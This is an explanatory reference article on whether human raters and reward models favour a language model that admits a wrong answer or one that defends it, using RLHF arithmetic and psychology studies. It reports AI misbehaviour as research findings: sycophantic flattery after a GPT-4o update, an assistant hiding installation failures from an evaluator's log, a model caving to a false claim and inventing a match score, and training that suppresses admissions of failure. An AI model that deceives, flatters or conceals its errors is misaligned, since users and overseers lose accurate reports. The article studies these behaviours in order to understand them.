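# How evaluators judge a language model that admits a wrong answer and one that defends it

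## What does it mean for a model to concede or persist, and how is it rated?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Their answers to factual questions are fluent but sometimes wrong. When a user objects to a wrong answer, the model can admit the mistake or defend its answer. Developers pay people to judge replies like these and also collect judgments from ordinary users. They use both to train new models and to compare models. If people reliably prefer admission or defence, training will push models that way, whether or not the developers want it.

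Suppose a user asks which woman first won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Grazia Deledda. The user correctly objects that it was Selma Lagerlöf, who won in 1909, seventeen years before Deledda. An evaluator then rates the model's reply. The model might concede by replying, "You're right, my answer was wrong. Selma Lagerlöf won in 1909." Or it might persist by replying, "The first was Grazia Deledda. Lagerlöf was a major novelist, but that distinction belongs to Deledda."

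A concession is a reply in which the model says its earlier answer was wrong, like the reply that takes back Deledda. Persistence is a reply that maintains the earlier wrong answer after a challenge, like the reply that sticks with her. A concession needs neither an apology nor the right answer, so "I was wrong about Deledda, but I don't know who it was" counts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses the same criterion for what it calls retraction, but it studies models taking back an answer unprompted, straight after giving it. Three small models did this for at most about a quarter of their wrong answers, even though their replies to separate follow-up questions contradicted those answers. Only the definition applies to the Lagerlöf case, because there a user has objected.

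No published experiment seems to have shown raters the same wrong answer both conceded and defended. Evidence about the comparison comes from related research, and most conclusions about it are inferences.

### Replies that fall in between

Plenty of replies fit neither definition neatly.

| Form | A reply about the prize | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial admission | "My answer was a little imprecise, though Deledda was among the first." | Admits a flaw, but not that the answer was wrong |
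| Hedge | "Accounts differ, and both names come up." | Neither |
| Change of subject | "Both novelists wrote beautifully about rural life." | Neither; the wrong answer stands |
| Silent correction | "Selma Lagerlöf won the prize in 1909." | Right answer, no admission |
| Apology with no change | "I'm sorry for the confusion. The first was Grazia Deledda." | Persistence |

Models often apologise without changing their claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put scripted challenges to 14 models and coded 32,340 replies, recording what happened to the original claim separately from whether the model apologised. The models kept the claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those kept the claim, compared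 with 68.1% of replies without an apology. Models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mildly worded challenges and 42.4% of replies to strongly worded ones.

These figures are not rates of persistence, because Alnasser and colleagues found that about 96% of the first answers to their factual questions were correct, so a model that held its ground there was usually right to. The study does show that apologetic wording and a changed claim don't always occur together, which is why the definitions above ignore the apology.

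It also suggests how blurred the middle ground is. Two expert coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained an apology (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91). On what had happened to the claim, kappa was only 0.54, rising to 0.67 when the four categories were merged into "kept" and "dropped". People who rate replies quickly, without a codebook, presumably agree no better.

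Models' replies can be similarly unclear when the mistake is the user's. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models respond to false statements embedded in requests for information, and 29.4% of the replies mixed disagreement with affirmation. In a follow-up study with 300 crowdworkers, some replies that pushed back still came across as neutral or even as agreement. Neither study had people judge a model's admission of its own error, but some raters would probably miss a heavily hedged admission too.

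### From a rating to a trained model

Training on human judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. Finally, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

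Here, a rater is a person whose scores or choices feed this process or decide comparisons between models. Approval means the score, preference or thumbs-up a rater gives a reply. Raters may score a single reply or choose between two, and the two formats may favour different replies. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on comparisons. Even when a rater marks the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, developers usually reduce it to one chosen reply and one rejected reply.

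The reward model turns those choices into numbers with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the conversation so far and $r(y \mid x)$ for the score of a reply $y$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

$$P(A > B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A \mid x) - r(B \mid x))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that each chosen reply is preferred to the rejected one. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If 60 raters in 100 picked the concession about Lagerlöf and 40 picked the defence of Deledda, the best-fitting gap would be $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, in favour of conceding. If the votes were reversed, the same gap would favour persistence. A fairly narrow majority therefore gives one kind of reply a lasting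 advantage, and the language model's training pushes towards that kind of reply each time a similar conversation comes up. Developers usually penalise the model for straying too far from its starting point, which limits the push without changing its direction.

Lambert writes that in a conversation of several turns, raters normally judge only the last reply, and the training step leaves the earlier turns out of its calculation. In the Lagerlöf case, the wrong answer about Deledda is therefore part of the prompt, and the rating applies to the model's next reply. A rater annoyed by the original mistake can express that only through the rating of the final reply. Lambert also notes that the chosen reply need not be correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other replies shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

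Developers train models on more than human approval. They also reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, and they use other AI models as judges. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preferences behind the latest models is not public. Human raters do influence current models, but it is hard to estimate how much from outside.

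That pull became visible after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The company concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable replies and that, combined with other changes, it had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. A signal of this kind would plausibly reward the concession in the Lagerlöf exchange, where the agreeable reply is also the honest one, but it would reward the same words just as much if the user had been mistaken.

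### Approval, trust and reliance

Most of the relevant research measures people's trust in the system, their impressions of its competence or honesty, or whether they follow its advice, not their approval. A concession can score well on some of these measures and badly on others.

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer and acting on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that researchers should measure the two separately, because a person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one highly only because it agrees with them. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, apparently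 because asking it was socially easier.

A concession seems most likely to have opposing effects on raters' beliefs about the system, such as how competent and honest it is. Admitting the mistake about Deledda looks honest, but it also reveals the error to raters who hadn't noticed it. This disclosure effect is separate from the conduct effect, which is the credit or blame the model gets for how it handled the challenge. Impressions of competence may matter more for what people do next. Participants in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) made an approve-or-reject decision, discussed it with an AI and then decided again. Of the kinds of trust the study measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and a warmer manner had no detectable effect on it. If that holds for factual questions, a gracious concession could please a rater and still leave users less inclined to act on the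 next answer, which can be sensible when the model has just been wrong.

Users can also prefer replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic replies, which side with the user regardless of merit, with non-sycophantic ones. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, both in imagined scenarios and in live chats. They also reported more trust in the model's performance and morals, although the sycophantic replies harmed their judgment.

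*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar result. Users rated an AI with an "objective" persona lower than the ordinary version on both trust (a mean of 3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). Neither study involved a model defending its own mistake. They suggest that people dislike disagreement in conversation, which would count against a model that persists. But a user who has just offered a correction may care more about being right than about being flattered, and these studies can't separate those two motives.

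In the studies of sycophancy, the various scores mostly rose and fell together, perhaps partly because people don't keep the qualities apart. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had outside readers score transcripts on many qualities and found that many of the scores reflected a single overall impression, which is called the halo effect. A rater who finds the Lagerlöf concession honest but a bit incompetent may well record only one of those reactions.

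### Users, onlookers and paid raters

The person judging the reply may be the user who raised the challenge, an onlooker who reads the exchange afterwards, or a paid rater following instructions. These roles can overlap. An ordinary user who clicks thumbs-up becomes a rater if the developer trains on the click, and a paid rater may either hold the conversation or read a transcript of someone else's. The user has a stake that the onlooker lacks, because a model that persists is implying that the user is mistaken.

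Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, measured how much users' and onlookers' ratings differ. They took conversations that users had held with four chatbots and rated, then paid other people to read and rate them. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32 for individual conversations. Averages for whole chatbots correlated at 0.97, though from only a handful of data points. The onlookers also barely agreed with one another. The gap may be narrower for factual disputes, which give onlookers something firmer to judge than the sympathetic conversation these older chatbots made. Still, the study is a reason not to treat an onlooker's rating of a single reply as the user's.

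In training, it is an open question whether the person who writes the prompts should also judge the replies, since that person may favour replies that agree with them. Lambert reports this question and credits it to the researcher John Schulman. In the Lagerlöf case, a rater who typed the challenge might favour the concession because it agrees with them, whether or not it is accurate.

### A wrong answer, a right challenge and a rater who may not know

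The comparison between conceding and persisting covers cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the challenge to it is right, though the rater may not know either fact. If the first answer were right or the challenge were wrong, the comparison would mean something different.

Users raise many objections in real conversations, not all of them sound. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies in two large collections of chatbot conversations. They separate checking ("Are you sure?") from challenging, where the user disputes the answer or offers another, as the user does with Lagerlöf. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% either checked or challenged it. We can't tell from the transcripts how often the users were right.

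Models that resist bad objections do not necessarily accept good ones. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions the least, but it also accepted corrections the least. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and accepted far more corrections. Counting only how often a model changes its answer would not show this difference. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that scripted objections turned correct answers into wrong ones more than 40% of the time in two very small models, and repaired wrong answers only about 13% of the time. The remaining 87% or so can't all count as persistence, because a model may also switch to another wrong answer or give no answer.

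Raters may realistically not know the correct answer. Google uses contractors at GlobalLogic to rate Gemini's replies, and Android Authority, relaying a TechCrunch investigation of December 2024, quoted the old instruction to skip any task for which the rater lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under newer guidelines, according to MSPoweruser's *Gemini AI responds with nonsense answers?*, contractors could no longer skip such prompts. A contractor who has never heard of Selma Lagerlöf and has no time to look her up must then judge the two replies largely on how they sound.

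## Why might a conceded error score lower than a defended one?

A contractor who has never heard of Selma Lagerlöf may well believe a reply that defends the wrong answer, Grazia Deledda, but a concession reveals the mistake. This disclosure effect counts against conceding. The conduct effect normally favours conceding, because raters may reward a model for admitting the error and mark down one that argues with a user who is right.

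Raters penalize a model for defending a wrong answer only if they notice the error, but a model that concedes alerts every rater to it. Which reply scores higher on average therefore depends heavily on how many raters would have noticed the error anyway.

### A simple model of the trade-off

The model below is an illustration made for this reference, and its numbers are invented. Suppose raters score each reply from 1 to 7, and six quantities determine the average score.

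| Symbol | Meaning | Value here | Evidence that helps to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Score of an answer the rater believes is right | 6 | Ratings of right and wrong answers |
| $L$ | Score of an answer the rater knows is wrong | 3 | The same, including whether raters mark an error down further once the model admits it |
| $q$ | Detection probability: the chance that a rater recognises a defended answer as wrong | Varies | Studies of confident advice that people can't check |
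| $b$ | Credit for conceding | 1 | Studies of people who admit being wrong, and of apologies by machines |
| $d$ | Extra penalty for defending a known error | 1 | Studies of people who refuse to admit being wrong, and of denials by machines |
| $v$ | Value of a corrected answer | 0 or 1 | Comparisons between kinds of chatbot concession |

If the model persists, a share $1-q$ of raters believe it and give $H$. The rest recognise the error and give $L-d$. The average score for persistence is

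$$(1-q)H + q(L-d).$$

Every rater who reads a concession knows about the error, so a concession earns $L+b+v$ whatever the value of $q$. Setting the two expressions against each other and solving for $q$ shows that concession wins when

$$q > \frac{H-L-b-v}{H-L+d}.$$

With the values in the table, the threshold is $(6-3-1)/(6-3+1) = 0.5$ when the model concedes without giving a corrected answer. If the model also gives the right answer and raters value that at one point, the threshold falls to 0.25.

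| Detection probability | Persistence | Concession alone | Concession with corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

"I was wrong about Deledda, but I don't know who it was" scores higher than the defence only if more than half of raters would catch the mistake. For "I was wrong, it was Selma Lagerlöf", the threshold is a little over a quarter. The share of raters who would catch the mistake is probably high here, because the user has already named the right woman and a rater can look her up in seconds. It would be much lower for a subtle bug in a long program.

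Suppose raters care only about whether the answer looks right, so that $b$, $d$ and $v$ are all zero. The threshold becomes $(H-L)/(H-L)$, which is 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so concession never scores higher than defense, and it ties only when every rater notices the error.

The gap between the two replies also splits neatly into the two effects. Subtracting the average for persistence from the score for concession gives

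$$-(1-q)(H-L) + (b+qd) + v.$$

The first term is the disclosure effect, the second is the conduct effect, and the last is the value of the correction. If 30% of raters would notice the error, disclosure lowers the model's score by 2.1 points and good conduct raises it by 1.3, so the concession scores 0.8 points lower than the defense. If the corrected answer were worth one point, the concession would score 0.2 points higher.

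Credit for conceding lowers the threshold more than an equal penalty for defending, because every rater who reads a concession can reward it, while only those who notice the error can penalize a defense. Raising the credit $b$ from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, while raising the penalty $d$ from 1 to 2 lowers it only to 0.4. Raters who are harsher about mistakes make conceding less attractive. If a known wrong answer scored 2 rather than 3, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, because admitting the error would lose more points. This harshness probably varies a lot. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 18% of responses to a factual error treated it as minor and about 9% as severe.

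### The same arithmetic in other settings

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of threshold from a formal analysis of human feedback. In its example, an AI assistant installs software while a human evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that any failure appears in the log, or it can suppress the error messages. A visible failure loses 5 points and a hidden one loses $5+r$, where $r$ is how much the evaluator dislikes hiding. When the log is empty, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

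Training then favours hiding whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, which is the threshold above with $H-L=5$, $d=r$ and no credit for admission or correction. If the evaluator doesn't mind hiding ($r=0$), training favours it at any suspicion short of certainty. If $r=5$, training favours it at any suspicion below one half. Simulated agents switched behaviour at the predicted point, but the evaluators were also simulated, so this confirms the arithmetic and doesn't show how suspicious real raters are.

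Lang and colleagues also found that an evaluator can be too suspicious. When the installation was unlikely to succeed, the assistant did best to stop, but stopping left the same silent log as a hidden failure. A sufficiently suspicious evaluator therefore trained the assistant to attempt the installation anyway. Something similar could happen when a model correctly insists on Lagerlöf to a mistaken user. To a rater who doesn't know the answer, this reply looks much like the wrong defence of Deledda, so a large penalty for defending errors would also lower the scores of some correct answers.

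The case where $b$, $d$ and $v$ are all zero resembles an ordinary test that awards a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that saying "I don't know" is never the best strategy on such a test, because a guess might be right. Of the ten widely used evaluations it examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost up to 100. Under the largest penalty, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 100/101, or about 99%, sure. These results concern admitting ignorance before answering. The choice is starker after a wrong answer, because conceding then means admitting a definite mistake.

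### When people disclose errors nobody had noticed

The closest experiment on the disclosure effect comes from journalism. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a Canadian who became an ISIS executioner. Participants then saw a retraction from the CBC, a critic's tweet questioning the story, both, or neither. The group that saw neither corresponds roughly to raters who miss a defended error, although the CBC stayed silent rather than defending the story.

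The retraction greatly reduced belief in the story, which was 63.3% with no correction, 53.2% after the critic's tweet and 19.0% after the retraction. But it also lowered trust in the CBC slightly, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, compared with no correction. Any trust the CBC gained by being honest did not make up for the trust it lost by disclosing the error.

Another comparison in the same experiment is closer to the case of a chatbot being challenged. Participants who saw a critic's tweet and then the retraction reported about 0.08 points less trust than those who saw only the tweet. So even after an outsider had raised doubts, admitting the error reduced trust more than saying nothing. However, the critic only asked pointed questions, and a user who flatly names Lagerlöf gives raters more evidence. Participants were also judging a whole news organisation on one obscure story, and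 a rater scoring a single reply would probably react more strongly.

Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, drew a more encouraging lesson in News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), an article about the study. He argued that an outlet should correct itself because, if others expose the error, "you're going to take the hit anyway" and the audience will be less well informed. This advice is sound when exposure is nearly certain ($q$ close to 1 in the model), but it gives an organisation much less reason to admit an error that nobody is likely to find.

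Research on "stealing thunder", psychologists' term for revealing damaging facts about oneself before someone else does, also mostly assumes that the facts will come out anyway. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993), 405 students judged two mock trials. Damaging evidence did less harm when the affected side raised it first than when the opponent did, apparently because the disclosure made that side more credible. Because the study measured this benefit relative to exposure, it is not evidence that confessing is better than keeping a secret that stays hidden.

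Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested what makes a confession more effective. Across six experiments, participants read about a politician or doctor who had done something wrong. He seemed more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert, when he explained why he had come forward or how he had discovered the problem. This may limit $b$ for a model giving factual answers, since raters who want a knowledgeable source could appreciate the honesty and still mark the reply down.

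The credit for confessing also depends on who confesses and to what. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that companies with a poor reputation benefited from disclosing bad news themselves, but that doing so made no difference to well-regarded ones. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that a brand did better to disclose a moral problem itself than to have a third party expose it, but gained nothing by doing so when the problem was a harmful product. A wrong fact is arguably closer to a faulty product than to a moral problem, which would suggest a small $b$ for a well-regarded chatbot. But both studies compared confession with exposure, and neither involved a machine conceding to the person who had corrected it.

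Hospitals face the same trade-off, because patients who never learn of an error can't sue over it. Michelle Mello and colleagues studied hospitals that discussed errors with patients and found no surge in malpractice claims, as Duff-Brown (2017) reports in *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits*. An earlier paper, *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007), had modelled the consequences of disclosure and concluded that the more pressing question was how much litigation would grow, although some commentators had argued that disclosure would reduce lawsuits by reducing anger. Good conduct can evidently offset the legal risk of disclosure in some settings. But patients have usually noticed that something went wrong and have a continuing relationship with the hospital, and neither may be true of a paid rater reading a transcript.

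Admitting a mistake can win people over even when nobody could have discovered it. In a study by Taly Reich and Sam Maglio, described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Want to be credible?*, people read one of two nearly identical headphone reviews. The review that mentioned the writer's earlier bad purchase was more persuasive, although 79% of readers followed the other one too. The earlier purchase had no bearing on whether the recommendation was right, so the reviewer gained credit for candour without losing any for accuracy. A model that concedes the Deledda answer can't do the same, because its mistake is in the answer the user asked for.

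In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), participants tended to see a chatbot's self-correction as a sign of honesty and to attribute the error to incomplete information. Some still trusted the chatbot less than they had before the error.

### When a program does the scoring

Reward models may give no credit for candour. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Hedging is different from conceding, but if reward models also penalised "I was wrong", $b$ would be negative. In the worked example, $b=-1$ raises the threshold to 1, so a concession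 without a corrected answer could never win, even though raters punish persistence. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing one pattern from the reward models' internal activity, so developers can probably correct some of it.

A program that checks answers catches every error it tests for, so $q=1$, but it typically gives no reward for honesty. Under the formula, admitting a failure and concealing it then score exactly the same, so training should favour neither. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models on arithmetic puzzles in roughly this way and measured how often they admitted a failed attempt when no user challenged them. Across 20 repeats of the same training, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from about 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, close to the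 starting model's 68%, with ten runs above the starting model and ten below.

Feng and colleagues found that their training method discouraged models from admitting failure. It rewarded or penalised whole replies, so the words admitting a failure were penalised along with the failure itself. This happened in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. Exempting those words from the penalty raised the rate of admission by 0.19 on average, in a pilot with only three pairs of runs.

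### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that every rater believes the concession, but raters have some reason to doubt it. In a test case from *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), the small model Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open. When a simulated user insisted that Alexander Zverev had won, the model apologised, agreed and supplied a false score for the final. A rater who has seen replies like that, or who thinks Deledda really was first, may mistake a genuine concession for caving in. The concession would then earn less than $L+b+v$, and the threshold would rise.

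An assistant that defends wrong answers becomes less persuasive as its errors accumulate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback as they went along, and an assistant that kept arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 56% of the time on the first trial and 35% on the fourth. Daily users may learn to distrust confident defences in the same way, which raises $q$. A paid rater who sees a single conversation has no such history, so ratings may reward persistence that regular users would eventually distrust.

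An average also hides how strongly raters feel. If 30% of raters notice the error and give the reply that defends it a 2, while the rest give it a 6, the reply averages 4.8. If the raters chose between two replies instead of scoring them, their votes would not show how annoyed the 30% were.

Finally, the model could apologise but still give Deledda as the answer. Alnasser and colleagues found that 85% of models' replies to a challenge validated the user in some way. An apology like this may get some of the credit for good manners and still convince uninformed raters. If it also softens the penalty from raters who know better, it could outscore both a blunt defence and an honest concession.

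## How do onlookers judge people who admit being wrong or refuse to?

The simple model depends on two quantities that nobody seems to have measured for chatbots: the credit a rater gives for conceding ($b$) and the penalty for defending a known error ($d$). Psychologists have measured something close to them in people. In a typical experiment, onlookers read about someone who turns out to be wrong. Half then read that the person admitted the error, and half that the person refused to. Both groups know about the error, so the difference between their ratings is a conduct effect. Onlookers nearly always rate the person who admitted the error higher, but the size of the difference varies a good deal, and it can reverse when the dispute isn't about a fact.

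### Entrepreneurs who back down

The most detailed work comes from business. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied people who refuse to "back down" despite evidence that they are wrong. Their first study followed 84 entrepreneurs in a US pitch competition. Each gave a short pitch and then answered questions for two minutes from venture capitalists, who sometimes raised facts that contradicted the pitch. Coders who didn't know what the study was testing read the transcripts and judged that 20 of the 84 had backed down. The odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times higher for those 20 than for the rest.

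Odds ratios tend to look larger than the corresponding ratios of success rates. The panel advanced 22 entrepreneurs, and the published figures are consistent with 11 of the 20 who backed down advancing (55%), compared with 11 of the 64 who didn't (17%). That is still a large difference, roughly three times the success rate.

This was field data, though, so backing down may not have caused the success. Founders who accept a point quickly may also have better businesses, and the analysis adjusted only for age and gender. Some of the paper's examples look more like taking advice than admitting an error. One founder, who had chosen to sell through Amazon, simply agreed to sell on a company site as well when asked about it. The investors who made the objections also judged the replies, much like a user who corrects a chatbot and then clicks thumbs-up, so they may have liked hearing that they were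 right.

The second study avoided most of these problems. John and colleagues asked 311 online participants to imagine they were investors. A moderator, described as the founder of more than ten businesses, pointed out that an entrepreneur's profit forecast left out labour costs and that including them would cut profits by 5%. Half the participants read that the entrepreneur updated his forecast, and the other half read that he insisted his calculation was correct. Support for sending him to the next round averaged 4.95 out of 7 when he backed down and 3.45 when he refused, a gap of about one standard deviation.

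Participants rated the entrepreneur who refused to back down as more confident (5.65 against 4.50) but less intelligent (3.97 against 5.13) than the one who backed down. John and colleagues then estimated how much each impression contributed to the 1.5-point advantage in support for the entrepreneur who backed down. Looking more intelligent added 0.87 points to that advantage, and looking less confident subtracted 0.20. Neither impression accounted for the remaining 0.83. The calculation assumes that the impressions produced the support, but participants may instead have decided whom to support first and then rated the traits to match.

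According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, one of this paper's co-authors, had manipulated data in at least four studies from other papers, which she denies. The other three co-authors told the Many Co-Authors project, which did not check their answers, that she collected none of the data for this paper. The abstract and results both report that people who refuse to admit being wrong look confident and unintelligent, but two summary sentences in the paper swap these traits by mistake.

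### Which quality the onlooker wants

If refusing to back down makes someone look confident and backing down makes them look intelligent, the better choice should depend on which quality the onlooker values. John and colleagues tested this with 186 participants, who read about two people in a debate. A moderator gave both debaters factual evidence against their positions, and only one changed his mind. Participants then chose which of the two would do better in a particular job. The one who changed his mind was picked by 72.9% of participants when the job was engineer and 48.9% when it was motivational speaker.

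This was a side-by-side choice, so the Bradley–Terry formula applies. It converts the 72.9% majority into a gap of about 0.99 in favour of backing down, and 48.9% into a gap of about −0.04, which is practically a tie. With roughly a hundred people or fewer in each group, 51.1% choosing the refuser is no evidence for the paper's suggestion that refusing might even help a would-be motivational speaker.

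In a larger replication, 807 participants each rated only one candidate, who either had or hadn't backed down, for one job. They rated candidates who had backed down as better suited to being a judge (4.38 against 2.87 out of 7) and to being a politician (4.18 against 3.33). The advantage was smaller for the politician, a job in which people value confidence highly.

A rater who asks who won a Nobel Prize presumably wants something closer to an engineer than to a motivational speaker, so these results favour conceding on the Deledda question. They would favour it less if the rater had asked for a pep talk, or if the rating instructions rewarded an assured tone. Applying the results to raters is an inference, because John and colleagues' participants chose a person for future work, while a rater scores one message.

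### An argument on Facebook

The experiments most like a chat transcript used a staged Facebook argument. In *When You Are Wrong on Facebook, Just Admit It*, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) showed 679 people a dispute between two anonymous users about a made-up food additive. Participant B had the better evidence and cited scientific papers. Only Participant A's last post differed between groups. In one version A wrote "I was wrong and you were right", and in another "I guess we agree to disagree". Three of the four experiments added a version in which A never replied. Readers then rated A's character and competence, and said whether they would like to interact with A.

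In the first experiment, with 88 people, admitting the mistake improved A's reputation and made people want to interact with him more. The second, with 238 people, found no significant effect on either. Some participants said the admission sounded sarcastic or insincere, so the researchers rewrote it. In the new version, A said that he had read B's sources, called the evidence "pretty strong" and thanked B for the links. Readers rated this post as polite and sincere. It improved A's reputation in both remaining experiments, but made people want to interact with him more in only one of them.

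Pooled across all four experiments, admitting being wrong had a correlation of 0.20 with a better reputation and 0.11 with others' wanting to interact. The final post therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in reputation scores and about 1% of the variation in willingness to interact. The gap in support in the pitch experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. One plausible reason for the difference is that the entrepreneur had plainly left something out of a calculation, while the additive argument left some room for debate.

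Some of the researchers' choices could have inflated the Facebook result. They didn't preregister their hypotheses, and they left out two undergraduate thesis projects on the same topic because the projects fell short of publishable standards. They also dropped participants who couldn't remember whether A had admitted being wrong. Dropping them makes sense for testing whether an admission works when people notice it, but raters who skim will miss some admissions, and their ratings still count.

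The researchers had considered scoring warmth and competence separately, but the two scores correlated at more than 0.70 in every experiment, so they kept a single reputation score. This looks like the halo effect that Müller and colleagues found in ratings of recommendation chatbots. It is slightly at odds with the pitch experiment, where onlookers clearly distinguished intelligence from confidence. People may be more willing to call someone confident but foolish than nice but incompetent.

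The failed experiment is perhaps the most useful one for understanding chatbots. Some readers gave little credit for a bare "I was wrong and you were right" because they doubted that the writer meant it. The version that worked showed what had changed A's mind. Readers could have the same doubt about a model that concedes in one stock sentence.

### Scientists, politicians and professors

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015), 281 published scientists read a scenario in which another team convincingly failed to reproduce a scientist's finding. They judged the scientist who admitted being wrong to be more competent and trustworthy than the one who refused. The participants were experts judging a peer, so the benefit of admitting an error isn't limited to onlookers outside the field.

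The public reacts in much the same way. In one of five later experiments, which Fickman describes in *Common*, a University of Houston press release, 500 people read an invented article about a failed replication. The scientist either said he seemed to have been wrong, said he still thought the effect was real, or declined to comment. Readers rated the scientist who admitted the error higher for expertise, integrity and benevolence than the other two. By contrast, the politician and doctor in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiments did not seem more expert after explaining their confessions. Admitting a factual error after new evidence may be different, because judging evidence well is part of being an expert.

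Onlookers may reward the admission, penalise the refusal, or both. The difference affects the threshold in the simple model, where credit for conceding counts for more than an equal penalty for defending. Most of these experiments compare an admission with a refusal, so they can't separate the two. Across two studies with 702 people in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), researchers who criticised their own work seemed more trustworthy and credible than those who didn't. In the second study, the difference came largely from the group who read about a researcher offering no self-criticism. Committing to reform helped a researcher's image, and rejecting reform hurt it. This suggests that a good part of the conduct effect may be a penalty for stubbornness, in which case conceding would help less where raters can't recognise stubbornness.

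Onlookers may care more about how a scientist handles evidence than about whether the original claim was true. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) reached that conclusion in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, from surveys of 4,786 US adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. If raters judged chatbots this way, how a model handled an error would often matter more than the error. But a scientist's reputation covers a career, in which careful methods predict future findings. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants that one answer, so a rater has much less reason to forgive a wrong fact because the model handled it well.

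Politicians are a harder test because voters have strong loyalties and often mock a change of mind as a flip-flop. *The Reputational Impact of Wrongness Admission by a Politician* (Henderson, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 736 people in total. Participants read an invented story in which a politician either admitted a factual error or refused to. The first study used a fictional Republican or Democrat, and the other three used Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Participants rated the politician who admitted the error as warmer and more competent, and supported him more. Neither his party nor the participants' ideology significantly changed the result.

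The Facebook researchers had worried that Trump's supporters and detractors might react in opposite ways to an admission from him. Henderson and colleagues found no sign of this, but their four studies had 736 participants in total and could easily have missed a modest difference between the two groups. If the finding holds, it is mildly encouraging for comparisons between chatbots, because raters might reward the same behaviour whether they like or dislike a particular company.

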